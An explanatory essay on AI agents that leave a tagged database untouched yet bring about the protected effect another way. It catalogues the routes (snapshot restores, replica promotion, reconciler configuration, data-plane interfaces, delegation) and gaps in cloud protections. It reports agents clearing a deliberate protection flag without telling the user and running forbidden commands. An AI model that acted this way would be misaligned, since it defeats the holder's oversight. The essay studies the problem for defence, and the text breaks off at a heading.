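# AI agents that respect a maintenance tag but reach the same effect another way

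## What does a maintenance tag tell an AI agent, and what does it leave unsaid?

A maintenance tag is a notice on a server, database, file or other part of a computer system, asking everyone else to leave it alone while somebody works on it. It can be a label stored with a cloud resource, an annotation on a running program, a status flag in an inventory, a comment at the head of a configuration file, or a change ticket that reserves the object for an afternoon. Normally only the holder, the person whose work the tag protects, may remove it. A tag, such as a label asking people not to write to a database, doesn't block any action and works because those who read it hold back. A lock, such as withdrawing everyone's permission to write to the database, makes an action fail whatever the person or program attempting it has read or intends.

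More and more readers of such notices are AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model itself only produces text, such as a request to list the databases or run a command. The software that carries out the request, which Roy (2026) calls the harness in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, adds the result to the model's input for the next step. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Coding agents now run this way with access to the command line, files and the network (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Overeager Coding Agents*), and often no person approves each step.

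### The orders database

In a hypothetical online shop, a fault has recorded some orders twice in the database. An engineer is checking the payment records by hand to decide which copies to delete. New orders would mix with the ones she is sorting, and she could delete good orders by mistake, so she tags the database "maintenance, no changes until 16:00". Meanwhile, the checkout is down, and a colleague who doesn't know about the repair asks an agent to get it working by 15:00.

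The engineer wants to prevent the protected effect, which is new orders entering the records before she has finished. The database is only the tagged object, the resource that carries her notice. A route is any chain of actions and systems by which the agent could bring about the protected effect, and the shop has more than one. An agent routes around the tag when it leaves the tagged object alone, or appears to, and produces the protected effect by another route. If customers' orders enter the records at 14:50, they spoil the repair whether or not the agent touched the database.

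### How the tag reaches the agent

The agent can learn about the tag only from text that enters its loop, most likely a tool's reply. If it asks the cloud provider's tool to describe the database, the reply may include the engineer's label, but if it connects to the database directly and asks for the latest orders, it gets only the orders. Whoever wrote the tool decided what its replies include, probably without considering maintenance.

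An agent can also get standing instructions from a rules file, a short document at the root of a code repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that applies to any agent working there. This file suits long-term rules. A notice that is up for only a few hours will not be in it unless the engineer thinks to add it.

Even when the words reach the agent, it is hard to predict how much weight it will give them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file. Two of its lines conflicted on the test tasks, though Dhuri had not planned this. One called for a safeguard against counting a repeated request twice, and the other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task, but OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the safeguard rule, and its score on tests it could not see fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent.

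Dhuri also put a filter, the software equivalent of a lock, in front of a mock service. The filter used no model, and it blocked all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent. Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice, though a scripting error left it unclear whether the file changed what the agents did at the boundaries the filter guarded.

A ticket is text too, but the agent sees the ticket only if it searches the ticketing system or somebody pastes the text into the request. The colleague in the shop did not know the ticket existed.

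The remaining source is the error message, which appears only if a lock blocks the action, since the engineer's label alone would never cause one. In the tests in *Door's Locked, Try the Window* (Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer, 2026), the basic requests did not mention that a file was read-only, and the agents found out when a write failed. From such an error, an agent learns that the write was refused but not why. Lim and Neo (2026) point out in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that an agent could take the error for a broken permission that needs fixing, and the models they tested did use the language of fixing ("let me fix").

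The harness can also encourage workarounds. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints instructions that advise a terminal agent, on a "Permission denied" error, to check the file's permissions "or try a different approach". Asking the user for help comes last on the list, after a retry. The same instructions do tell the agent to find out which process holds a lock file before deleting it. This advice is sensible for everyday faults, but when somebody has set up a refusal on purpose, "try a different approach" comes close to an instruction to get around it.

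### Locks and tags in industry

Factories have an older practice for the same situation. In lockout-tagout, a worker who is about to service a machine shuts it down, turns off the switch or valve that supplies its energy, and padlocks that switch or valve, usually attaching a tag with a name and a reason. Only that worker has the key. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made this a general rule in 1989 in response to simple accidents. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) describes the death of a man who was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles, when a colleague dusting the control room knocked a toggle switch and the mixer's door closed on his head. In a 1980 survey of injured workers, 176 answered about machines that somebody had turned off before the work began. In 91 of those cases, somebody had accidentally turned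 the machine back on.

Under 29 CFR 1910.147, reproduced in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), a lockout ensures that equipment "cannot be operated" until the device is removed, while a tagout indicates that it "may not be operated". Employers must use a lock where the switch or valve can take one, unless they can show that a tag protects workers just as fully.

Employers who rely on tags must also train their workers in the limits of tags. Paragraph (c)(7)(ii) gives six, and OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool*, an online training guide, repeats them:

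- A tag is essentially a warning device and does not provide the physical restraint of a lock.
- Nobody may remove it without authorization from the person responsible for it, and it is "never to be bypassed, ignored, or otherwise defeated".
- Everyone whose work brings them into the area must be able to read and understand it.
- Its materials must withstand the conditions of the workplace.
- It "may evoke a false sense of security", so workers need to understand it as one part of a larger program.
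- Its fastening must keep it from coming off by accident.

The last of these concerns a physical fastening, which the rule requires to hold to at least 50 pounds, but it also applies to software. A label stored with a database disappears if somebody deletes the database and rebuilds it. A software tag can also create the same false sense of security. The engineer keeps deleting rows because she believes that nobody is adding any.

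Tags alone can work very well among people. One company told OSHA that its employees had worked over 488 million hours under a tag system between 1980 and 1988, with only one lost-time accident even marginally related to tagging. In that accident, heat passed through a closed, tagged valve that had no further valve behind it. OSHA accepted that several utilities and chemical plants had used tags successfully for years, and attributed this to detailed procedures, extensive training, regular reinforcement and, above all, discipline for anyone who violated a tag. These measures all act on the people who read the tag. An agent brought in for a single task has had no training on the site and has no job to lose, so the good record of those plants is weak evidence about how agents will treat the same tags.

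Locks have limits too, since they work only when somebody puts them on, and in the right place. The *Hazardous Energy Control Resource Guide* (2025) from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, cites a study of 348 accident investigations, which found that in more than half of them nobody had attempted a lockout. The 1980 survey includes two injuries on machines that workers had locked out. In one case, the lock was on the wrong power line. In the other, somebody had spliced a second line into the wiring beyond the lock.

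The comparison has one weakness. OSHA's rule exists to protect people from injury, while the engineer's label on the orders database protects a piece of work. A closer match is the "administrative lock and tag" that SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California, recognizes for configuration or operational purposes but does not allow as the only protection for workers.

### Not seeing, ignoring, routing around

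An agent can let the engineer down in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

An agent may change the database in good faith because the tag never appears in the text it reads. This is probably common. Dhuri cites a registered study which found that agents rarely look up a repository's contribution rules on their own. OSHA requires that everyone in the area be able to read the tag to prevent this failure. For software, this would mean that every tool that can reach the database also returns the tag.

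An agent may read a maintenance tag and act on the tagged object anyway. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from users, including one whose rules file prohibited version-control commands. Codex ran one anyway and rolled back six hours of unsaved work. An agent can also ignore a lock if it is able to remove it. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found a file it could not change, correctly identified the flag on it as a deliberate protection, cleared the flag, and carried on without telling the user. A lock that the agent cannot remove stops it from ignoring the notice in this way.

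An agent may instead work around the tag, and locking the tagged object is not enough to prevent this. Lim and Neo repeated their test with a written rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. In one run, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first tried to make the file writable, then reread the rule, left the file untouched, and put the new code in a different, unprotected file. Transcripts from Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer show the reasoning behind such workarounds. Models told not to edit read-only files commonly took this to forbid unlocking the file but permit any workaround that left the file itself unedited.

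An agent can behave this way while doing the job it was given, without aims of its own, if it uses more access than anyone meant it to. Lim and Neo call the behavior overeagerness and distinguish it from scheming, in which a model works toward goals that diverge from the user's. Qu and colleagues treat overstepping as a problem of authorization, separate from failures of ability.

Both experiments used write-protected files, so they show how agents respond when a write is refused. Agents might respect a bare label more, because it contains words, or less, because nothing enforces it. It is also unclear whether Kimi K3 defeated the purpose of the protection, because the error and the rule named a file but gave no reason. If the team had protected the file because someone was rewriting it, adding code elsewhere did no harm. If the team had wanted the program's behavior to stay the same, the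 new code changed it anyway.

The holder is also less likely to notice routing around than either of the other two failures. When the engineer returns to her screen, the tag is where she left it. The agent's log may show no action that violates the tag's wording, and may even record that the agent read the tag and complied.

### What five words leave out

*Lockout/Tag out*, from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS), lists five things an industrial tag should state: what is out of service, why, for roughly how long, who is responsible, and whom to contact for more information. The tag on the orders database provides only two of these. It identifies what is out of service by being attached to the database, and it gives a time.

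The most harmful omission is the reason for the maintenance, because it determines which effects the tag is meant to prevent. The engineer is sorting duplicate orders, but she could have written the same tag while replacing a failing disk. In that case, pointing the checkout at a standby copy of the database would do no harm, and she might well have suggested it. With the duplicates half sorted, the same step could disrupt her work, because the copy stays in sync with the original and new orders would appear among the ones she is checking. An agent that has read only "maintenance" cannot tell these cases apart. The word "changes" is also ambiguous. The engineer counts a customer's order as a change, but an agent could reasonably take the word to mean changes to the database's settings or structure, and treat an order as ordinary traffic.

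The tag also doesn't mention any other route to the same effect, and even CCOHS's list would not help here. Industrial tags can leave this out because of where they hang. OSHA's rule puts the tag where the lock would have gone, on the switch or valve that the energy passes through, so a worker who goes to start the machine sees it. The engineer's label hangs on the machine itself, and nothing marks the standby copy, the stored settings from which the shop builds its database, or the other programs that write orders. There can be many such routes. Roy listed fifteen ways an agent could read a single set of protected files in one research code.

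OSHA requires every lock and tag to identify the employee who applied it, but the label in the shop has no name on it. An agent that reads it and rightly stops can therefore report only to the colleague, who did not hang it, cannot explain it, and wants the checkout back by three. The engineer could quickly tell the agent whether customers may place orders before 16:00 by any means, if the agent knew to ask her.

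## By what routes can an agent produce the effect a tag was meant to prevent?

Suppose the agent working on the shop's checkout has read the engineer's label and decided to leave the orders database alone, without asking anyone what the label is for. It still has to get the checkout taking orders by 15:00 and store those orders somewhere. It can rebuild the database elsewhere, move the shop onto a replica, edit a configuration file that another program applies to the database, write to the database through an interface where the label has no effect, or let another program, account or agent do the writing.

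An agent can take these routes without breaking into anything, because they use features that cloud vendors document for everyday work. An agent that looks after a shop's systems will often have permission to use those features long before anyone adds a tag.

### Rebuilding the database from a snapshot or a template

A snapshot is a saved copy of a whole database server at one moment. Companies typically take one every night so they can recover from a failure. In the shop, the agent could restore last night's snapshot and change the checkout's settings so that orders go to the restored database.

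Restoring a snapshot leaves the tagged database untouched. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, a restore always creates a new database server with its own name, according to AWS's *Restoring to a DB instance*. The new server is usable while its data is still loading in the background, which helps an agent with a deadline.

The engineer's afternoon of work is wasted, and she keeps cleaning a database that the shop no longer uses. The snapshot is older than her deletions, so all the duplicates are back in the shop's records, and new orders are being added alongside them.

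Her label doesn't carry over with the data either. Whoever restores a snapshot can supply new tags. If they supply none, AWS attaches the tags the original server had at the time of the snapshot, so a label added after the snapshot, such as this afternoon's, is missing. Conversely, a snapshot taken this afternoon could put "no changes until 16:00" on a database that somebody restores in March. The new server also gets default network rules unless the agent picks others, so if the engineer had used the old server's rules to block the checkout, they would no longer apply. Deletion protection is a separate AWS setting and is off by default.

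The agent may not need to edit the checkout. AWS's *Renaming a DB instance* gives a procedure for replacing a database without changing any application code. The operator stops the traffic, renames the old server, and gives its former name to the restored copy. Tags stay with the server they were on, so the tag ends up on the renamed server, which no longer serves customers, and the copy that replaced it has no tag. Renaming restarts the old server, though, so an agent that took "no changes" seriously would probably edit the checkout's settings instead.

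Templates offer another way to rebuild. Terraform, a widely used tool from the company HashiCorp, builds infrastructure from text files that list each resource and its settings. It also keeps a record, the state, of which real resource belongs to which entry in the files. When somebody applies the files, Terraform compares the two. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* lists what happens next:

- Terraform creates any resource that is in the files but not in the state.
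- It destroys any resource that is in the state but no longer in the files.
- It updates a resource whose settings have changed.
- If the cloud provider doesn't allow that update on a live resource, it destroys the resource and builds a replacement.

The agent can copy the database's entry under a new name, and Terraform will build a second, empty orders database. Editing the original entry is riskier because Terraform may have to replace the whole database, including its records and label, even if the agent means to change only one setting.

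Terraform can also remove the label on its own. By default it plans to undo any difference between a live resource and its entry in the files, including a label that the engineer added by hand. HashiCorp's documentation shows how to exempt a setting from this, using tags as the example.

Restoring backups and applying templates is a large part of the job for an agent that manages the shop's infrastructure. The permission to create a new database is also separate from any permission on the old one, so the agent keeps it whatever the engineer does to the tagged server.

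### Changing a replica and moving traffic to it

A replica is a copy of a database that follows the original, called the primary. When a row changes in the primary, the database software sends the change to the replica, which applies it a little later, though the delay can vary a lot. Companies use replicas to share the work of answering queries and to have a spare. To put the spare into service, somebody promotes it, which turns it into an independent database that accepts new data.

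AWS's *Promoting a read replica to be a standalone DB instance* describes how to recover from a failed primary by promoting the replica, directing traffic to it, and creating a new replica to follow it. Promotion takes several minutes, or longer for a large database. If checkout is down and an agent has agreed not to touch the database, the agent could easily conclude that these instructions apply.

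AWS also recommends this route when nothing has failed. Building an index on a large table can slow a database down for everyone, so for MySQL and MariaDB, AWS suggests making the change on a replica, promoting the replica, and pointing the applications at it. This is a sensible way to avoid disruption, but it also lets an agent follow official instructions and deliver a changed orders database without changing the one tagged "no changes".

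The effect on the engineer's work depends on whether copying continues. Promoting an AWS read replica stops the copying. The new database then reflects only the deletions that had already reached the replica, so she would have to work out which of her changes survived. AWS tells users to stop all writes to the primary and let the replica catch up before promoting it. But the engineer is one of the people writing, and her label doesn't include a name for the agent to contact.

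With some other systems, copying continues in the opposite direction. CloudNativePG is a program that runs PostgreSQL databases on Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines. According to CloudNativePG's *Failure Modes*, it handles a failed primary by promoting the most up-to-date standby and redirecting the address that applications use for writing. The former primary then synchronizes with the new one. If this happened to the orders database, customers' new orders would be written to the copy the engineer had tagged, and any deletion that had not reached the standby before the promotion would be reversed.

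Promotion is an emergency procedure, so whoever is on call needs permission for it in advance. If an agent is on call, it has that permission too.

### Editing the configuration that a reconciler applies

A reconciler is a program that keeps changing a live system until it matches a stored description. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares it to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room closer to the temperature someone has set. In Kubernetes, where reconcilers are called controllers, the description might specify three copies of the checkout program. The controller starts or stops copies until there are three, and if one later crashes, it starts another.

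Many companies keep these descriptions in Git, a system for storing and tracking versions of code, and use a reconciler such as Argo CD to apply every new version. Suppose the shop does this, and the checkout is down because the orders database has reached its connection limit. The agent raises the limit in the file that describes the database and saves the new version to Git. Argo CD, which checks for new versions every two to three minutes by default, applies the higher limit to the tagged database, and the checkout starts writing orders again.

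The agent never contacted the database or Argo CD. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* presents this as a benefit, because the programs that release new software need access only to Git. The reconciler makes the change with its own permissions, which the shop gave it for this purpose. The engineer's label is on the live database, not in the file. If she later checks who changed her database, she will probably find the reconciler's account in the log and have to trace the change back to Git to find the agent.

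Reconcilers can also undo protection that the engineer set up by hand. Suppose she had changed a setting on the cloud provider's website to keep the checkout out of the database. Crossplane, a reconciler that manages cloud resources, treats its stored description as the "source of truth" and reverses changes that people make anywhere else. Argo CD does this only if somebody has turned on its self-healing option, in which case it tries again after five seconds by default. Even with the option off, when an application draws its description from several sources, a change in one of them can trigger an update that overwrites a manual change, so an agent could reopen the database by editing something unrelated.

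### Using a tool or interface that does not read the tag

Cloud resources usually have two interfaces. The control plane is used to create, configure and delete a resource, and the data plane is used to read and write its contents. On Microsoft Azure, requests to the two go to different web addresses. A label on a database belongs to the control plane, but a customer's order arrives through the data plane, where the database checks the checkout system's password and permissions but normally not the label.

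In the shop, the agent looks up the database in the control plane, sees the maintenance tag, and changes none of the database's settings. It then finds that the checkout is using an old password, so it gives the checkout the current one and restarts it. Orders start reaching the database. The agent has modified only the checkout, which has always had permission to write to the database. The agent might go further and load the orders that customers tried to place during the outage, using an import tool that connects to the database the same way.

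Sometimes the control plane and the data plane offer the same action. In Azure, each has an operation for deleting a shared folder. According to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*, if the storage account is locked, the control-plane operation fails but the data-plane operation succeeds. Microsoft recommends the control-plane operation, which respects the lock. But an agent whose instructions advise trying a different approach after a refusal could still delete the folder by switching to a tool that uses the data plane.

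### Passing the work to a scheduled job, another account or another agent

Automated systems routinely delegate work. When someone submits a job to Kubernetes, the job controller registers the required programs with a central server, and other components start them. The account that requests work is therefore often different from the account that carries it out, and a rule that restricts one may not restrict the other.

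Suppose the shop also sells through partner websites, and a scheduled job already copies their orders from a queue into the database every half hour. The agent can set the checkout to put its orders in the same queue. The checkout is working by 14:40, but at 15:00 the job writes the new orders into the records that the engineer is sorting. If the job ran only at midnight, this would be a good solution, and the engineer might have proposed it herself. The agent needs to check the schedule to know whether the job will write to the records while she is still sorting them.

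The agent could also use another account. If the engineer has withdrawn the checkout's permission to write, a reporting program or an administrator's account may still have it. Systems often make it easy to use several accounts. In Crossplane, for example, each resource's description can name the credentials to use, so different resources can log in to the same cloud provider with different rights. Of all the routes, this comes closest to a break-in. An agent that searches the shop's files for a password nobody gave it has exceeded its authority, regardless of the label. It is much more ordinary for an agent to pick from several accounts already in its configuration, but this also lets the orders through.

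An agent can also give the job to a second agent, with a short instruction to connect the checkout to the orders database and confirm that a test order goes through. If the first agent doesn't mention the tag, perhaps only to keep the instruction short, the second can act in good faith. The engineer who placed the tag would then find one log in which the first agent read it and changed nothing, and another in which the second wrote to the database without ever having seen it.

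### How far the platforms' locks and protections reach

The large platforms offer the engineer stronger protections than a tag, and they document the limits of those protections fairly openly.

Azure's resource locks override the permissions of every user, and a lock on a resource group covers everything in the group, including resources added later. One type of lock prevents deletion, and the stricter type, ReadOnly, also prevents changes. However, both apply only to the control plane. In Microsoft's example, a ReadOnly lock on a database server protects the server's settings, but people can still create, update and delete the data inside.

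The same locks can block actions that hardly look like changes. A ReadOnly lock on a group that contains a virtual machine prevents anyone from restarting the machine. But users can still indirectly delete what a lock protects. Azure Databricks, a data-analysis service, keeps its infrastructure in a locked group, and Microsoft tells users who want to remove that group to delete the service, which deletes the group too. A lock also doesn't stop anyone from canceling the whole subscription, although Azure then deactivates the resources and waits before deleting them permanently.

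AWS has a setting called termination protection for its virtual servers, which it calls EC2 instances. (Terminating an instance means getting rid of it for good.) The setting blocks requests to terminate the server, whether they come from the website or from a program. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* gives four exceptions:

- Somebody logged in to the server can shut it down from the inside, and if its settings say that a shutdown means termination, the server is gone.
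- Auto Scaling, the service that adds and removes servers as demand changes, can terminate a server that is unhealthy or no longer needed.
- AWS can terminate the server itself as part of a scheduled event.
- Spot Instances, which AWS can take back at any time, can't have the protection at all.

An agent could remove a protected server by reducing the number of servers in its group and letting Auto Scaling choose which one to terminate. A separate AWS setting, scale-in protection, guards against this. But according to AWS's *Use instance scale-in protection to control instance termination*, that setting doesn't stop Auto Scaling from replacing a server that fails its health checks, or people from terminating the server by hand. A third setting prevents the health-check replacement. With all three in place, an agent can still shut the server down from inside or use an Auto Scaling command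 that terminates a chosen server.

Error messages from this protection can also mislead an agent into thinking that no servers were terminated. AWS describes a request to terminate four servers, two in each of two data-center zones, when one server is protected. The request returns an error, but AWS still terminates both servers in the zone that doesn't contain the protected one.

Aurora, one of AWS's database services, has a similar gap. Its setting against deletion applies to the cluster, but people can still delete the individual database servers in it, according to AWS's *deletionProtection*.

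Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting is a line in a resource's entry in the template. While the line is there, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the resource. Terraform keeps no other record of the protection, so if somebody deletes the entire entry and applies the files, Terraform destroys the resource because it no longer appears in them. An agent in the shop could cause this while tidying up. After building a replacement database, it removes the old entry from the template, and the next time anyone applies the files, Terraform deletes the database that the engineer is working on. In *Prevent_destroy with apply*, on HashiCorp's forum, nurhun asked how to protect critical resources from this. The reply was that the only sure way is to use a policy in a separate system, because anyone who can edit the template can also edit the protection.

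### Markers that only some programs obey

Other protections are more like tags, except that a particular program checks for them. Kubernetes calls each of its machines a node and each running unit of software a pod. Before maintenance on a node, an administrator can cordon it, which marks it as closed to new work. Kubernetes' *Nodes* explains that the scheduler, which assigns pods to nodes, then stops placing new ones there. Pods already on the node keep running, and new pods can still start there if they belong to a DaemonSet, a type of workload meant to run on every node, such as a program that collects logs. If the checkout was on the engineer's node before she cordoned it, it will keep taking orders. To empty the node, an administrator has to move the existing pods off it as a separate step.

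Reconcilers have pause annotations, short notes stored with a resource that stop the reconciler from acting on it. Crossplane's annotation stops Crossplane from updating a resource, but it doesn't stop anyone from logging in to the cloud provider and changing the real database there. The pause makes such changes more likely to last, because Crossplane no longer reverses them. CloudNativePG's annotation turns off all automatic work on a database cluster. That would keep a standby from taking over while the engineer is working, but it would also leave the shop without a spare if the primary really failed. CloudNativePG recommends it only for emergencies. The annotation doesn't stop a program from connecting to the database and writing to it.

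In a system with several controllers, a pause annotation works only if every controller checks for it. Other organizations write controllers for Cluster API, a set of tools for managing Kubernetes clusters. Cluster API's *Supported Labels* states that controllers "must check the existence of this annotation", but if a programmer forgot to include that check, the controller would keep acting on the paused resource. The same list includes a second annotation for resources that can't pause instantly, so a resource can be marked as paused for a while before its controller stops.

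A pause can also fail when a higher-level object controls the paused one. Argo CD lets users turn off automatic updates for a single application, but this has no effect if the application belongs to an ApplicationSet, which manages many applications at once. The user has to make the change in the ApplicationSet instead. Argo CD also has an experimental annotation that halts all of its processing for one application.

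The most detailed account of a pause is *Pause orchestration on ECK*, from Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine. It describes an annotation for maintenance windows, still marked as planned. While the annotation is in place, Elastic's controller performs no upgrades, adds no capacity and makes no other changes to the main description. To keep the system healthy during a long pause, the controller continues other work, including renewing certificates, maintaining network services, and updating users and roles. An agent could therefore probably still create a new user with permission to write.

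Elastic's controller saves the changes it skips and applies them all at once when somebody removes the annotation. If an agent edited the description at 14:30, the edit would appear to have no effect. If the engineer then lifted the pause at 15:30 for a quick test, the edit would take effect while she was still working. The controller issues a warning if changes are already waiting when the pause begins.

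The table sets the engineer's label, and the platform protections closest to it, against each kind of route.

| Route | What the tag covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from a snapshot or template | The original database. `prevent_destroy` also blocks its destruction while the line stays in the template. | The new database, which may have no label. Destruction of the original once somebody deletes its entry. |
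| Changing a replica and moving traffic to it | The primary. | The replica, before and after promotion, and the address that tells the checkout where to write. |
| Editing the configuration that a reconciler applies | The live database. A pause annotation also stops the controller that checks for it. | The stored description, other controllers, and changes that wait for the pause to end. |
| Using an interface that does not read the tag | Control-plane requests, if the agent's tool shows the label. An Azure lock blocks these outright. | Everything on the data plane, including customers' orders. Deletion of a parent service. |
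| Passing the work to a job, account or agent | Whoever reads the label. Termination protection blocks direct requests, and a cordon stops the scheduler from placing new pods. | Jobs already on a schedule, Auto Scaling, existing pods and DaemonSets, and any agent that gets the task without the label. |

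## When is another route a fair alternative, and when does it defeat the tag?

Many detours are helpful. If the accounts department wants the week's sales figures while the engineer is sorting duplicates, an agent can run the report on the standby copy, and she will probably be glad that it stayed out of the database she is working on. But if the agent promotes that copy to take customers' orders, it disrupts her work. Both detours use the standby and leave the tagged database alone, so the agent can't tell which is acceptable by checking which database it touches.

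A better test is whether the tag's holder would object if she knew what the agent was about to do and what it would cause before she finished the maintenance. The agent has to work out what the protected effect is and what the other route will lead to, including what scheduled jobs and reconcilers will do with the result. Only objections about the protected effect count. The engineer's tag doesn't entitle her to block the sales report because she thinks it's a waste of time.

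Usually the agent can only guess at the holder's answer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a relevant passage from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The passage tells models not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same caution makes sense with a tag's holder. If a detour is harmless on every sensible reading of the tag, the agent can take it and mention it. If that depends on why the tag is there, the agent should ask, because its guess is not permission.

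### Three things a tag may protect

The engineer's label could protect the object itself, as with the failing disk earlier. It could protect an assumption she relies on, such as the records staying unchanged while she sorts them. Or it could be meant to prevent a wider effect, such as any change to customer data, wherever the shop keeps it.

Suppose the agent sets up a small separate database, points the checkout at it, and plans to copy the new orders across after the maintenance. The checkout is working by 15:00, and nothing has reached the tagged database.

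If the disk is failing, this route is a fair alternative, because it puts no load on the disk and the engineer can replace the disk without interference.

If she is sorting duplicates, the detour is fair only if she knows about it. The order records stay unchanged, as she assumed, but she is checking them against the payment records, which now include payments with no matching order in her database. She could think she deleted those orders by mistake and start restoring records. A short message telling her to ignore payments made after 14:50 would prevent this. The agent should also wait for her go-ahead before copying anything across, since 16:00 was only her estimate.

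Now suppose the fault attaches orders to the wrong customers' accounts, and she wants no more customer data saved until she has fixed it. The checkout makes the same mistake wherever it stores an order, so the separate database gets bad records too. Using that database defeats the tag even though the tagged one hasn't changed, and messaging the engineer doesn't make it acceptable. The agent has to leave the checkout down and tell the colleague why.

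The table applies the same three purposes to all three detours.

| Detour | The disk is failing | The records must stay still | No customer data may change anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the sales report on the standby | Fair | Fair, though the figures may include duplicates | Fair |
| Holding new orders in a separate database | Fair | Fair if the engineer knows and decides when to copy them | Defeats the tag |
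| Promoting the standby to take orders | Fair | Defeats the tag | Defeats the tag |

An agent that can't find out the reason for the tag can still run the sales report, but it needs to ask before taking either of the other two detours. If nobody answers, the separate database is less risky than promotion because the agent can move or delete the held orders later. It is still a risk, and the shop loses sales every hour the checkout is down, so somebody with authority over both the sales and the repair should decide.

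### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online encyclopedia entry, that forbidding one method tends to produce a close substitute. Suppose a system chooses a plan because it scores best by the system's own measure, and the programmers then add a penalty for that plan. The system switches to whichever plan now scores best, which may well be the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

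Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving them heroin. The programmers penalize that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize a list of drugs, and it plans research into a new drug that isn't on the list. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do this, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin. After the last patch, it behaves well until it is capable enough to think of altering people's brains directly. By then, the programmers can no longer edit it if it resists.

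The system maximizes a utility function U₁ and settles on a plan X₁. People dislike X₁, so they add a penalty term P₁, which is negative for the plans they want to exclude, and the system maximizes U₂ = U₁ + P₁. This seems to work until the system gains more options. It then settles on X₂, the smallest change to X₁ that avoids P₁, and people need another penalty term, P₂.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

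- The system chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that leads from a blocked option to others that meet the same criterion.
- There are too many options near the forbidden one for anybody to be sure of describing them all. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can check every square and confirm that none works like the center. With drugs, nobody can do this.
- The system has no exact definition of what people value in that domain. A chess program does have one, because the rules define a win, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its idea of a good result.

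The shop fits the second condition because there are many routes to the records, and it fits the third as long as the agent doesn't know why the tag is there. It fits the first more loosely. An agent that tries something else after each refusal is carrying out a search of this kind, although nobody wrote it a utility function.

The substitute isn't always harmful, though. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the system probably chose the banned behavior because it scored highly. In the shop, the colleague wants orders in the records and the engineer wants them kept out, so the same feature makes a plan score well and does the damage, and any good substitute is likely to share it. With a failing disk, the colleague wants orders stored and the engineer wants less load on one machine, so the agent's second choice could easily satisfy both.

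Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's entry that the concern is basically sensible, but that a design of the form "maximize this, but rule out those bad solutions" looks doomed anyway, for many reasons. He therefore takes the argument as a case against building systems that pursue an explicitly defined goal, and expects reasonable people to build something else. Yudkowsky thinks advanced agents will maximize something over a rich set of options, and suggests that he and Christiano may really disagree about this.

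A language model receives a rule in words and can consider what the rule is for. If it understands why the engineer wants the records to stay unchanged, it can reject every plan that adds orders to them, including plans the engineer never thought of. Yudkowsky accepts that one instruction would be enough for a system whose concept of "low-value" covered everything that people consider low-value, but he doubts that people could convey such a concept with a few patches or labeled examples. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a very complicated set of molecules. His objection is weaker now that language models learn such words from an enormous amount of human writing.

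Understanding a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In the run by Lim and Neo described earlier, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly recognized a flag as deliberate protection and cleared it anyway. The agent also has to know the holder's purpose and give it more weight than its own task. Some recent models still read rules very literally. More capable agents will probably understand tags better, but they will also find more routes to the same effect, and it will take tests to show which matters more.

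### Rules about actions and rules about effects

The engineer could write a rule about actions, such as "do not write to the orders database", or one about effects, such as "no new orders in the records until I have finished".

Rules about actions are easy to follow and to check. The agent doesn't have to predict anything, a filter can block the forbidden request, and anyone can look in the log to see whether the agent sent it. But such a rule covers only the actions its author thought of, so an agent can promote the standby without breaking the engineer's rule.

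A rule about effects also covers routes that nobody listed, but people may disagree about what it means. If the engineer writes "no changes to customer data", it is unclear whether a customer may correct a delivery address. A strict reading would also forbid refunds and password resets that would not harm her work.

These rules are also harder to check, because the effect can come later and through another program. If the agent uses the partner websites' queue, its own log shows nothing wrong, and the scheduled job later breaks the rule.

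OpenAI gives its models both explicit rules and considerations to weigh. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI keeps explicit rules instead of relying on a few broad goals. A model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation, so specific rules make its behavior more predictable. They also give people something concrete to criticize and revise. For side effects, however, OpenAI asks its models to balance finishing the task quickly and well against minimizing irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the objective, reducing bad surprises and favoring steps they can undo. An agent with a 15:00 deadline could get this balance wrong in good faith.

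Yudkowsky recommends a third approach, listing what a system may do and excluding everything else. In the shop, the agent might be allowed to read logs, run reports on the standby and restart the checkout, but have to ask before doing anything else. This closes most of the unlisted routes without anyone having to predict them, but it also rules out harmless actions that nobody listed. An allowed action can still turn out to be a route around the tag. If the checkout was down only because it had lost its connection, restarting it sends orders straight into the database.

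The engineer could combine these approaches in a few sentences: "No new orders in the records until I say so. That includes promoting the standby and running the partner import. Reports from the standby are fine." The first sentence covers routes she hasn't thought of. The second names specific actions a filter can block, and the third keeps the agent from refusing harmless work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

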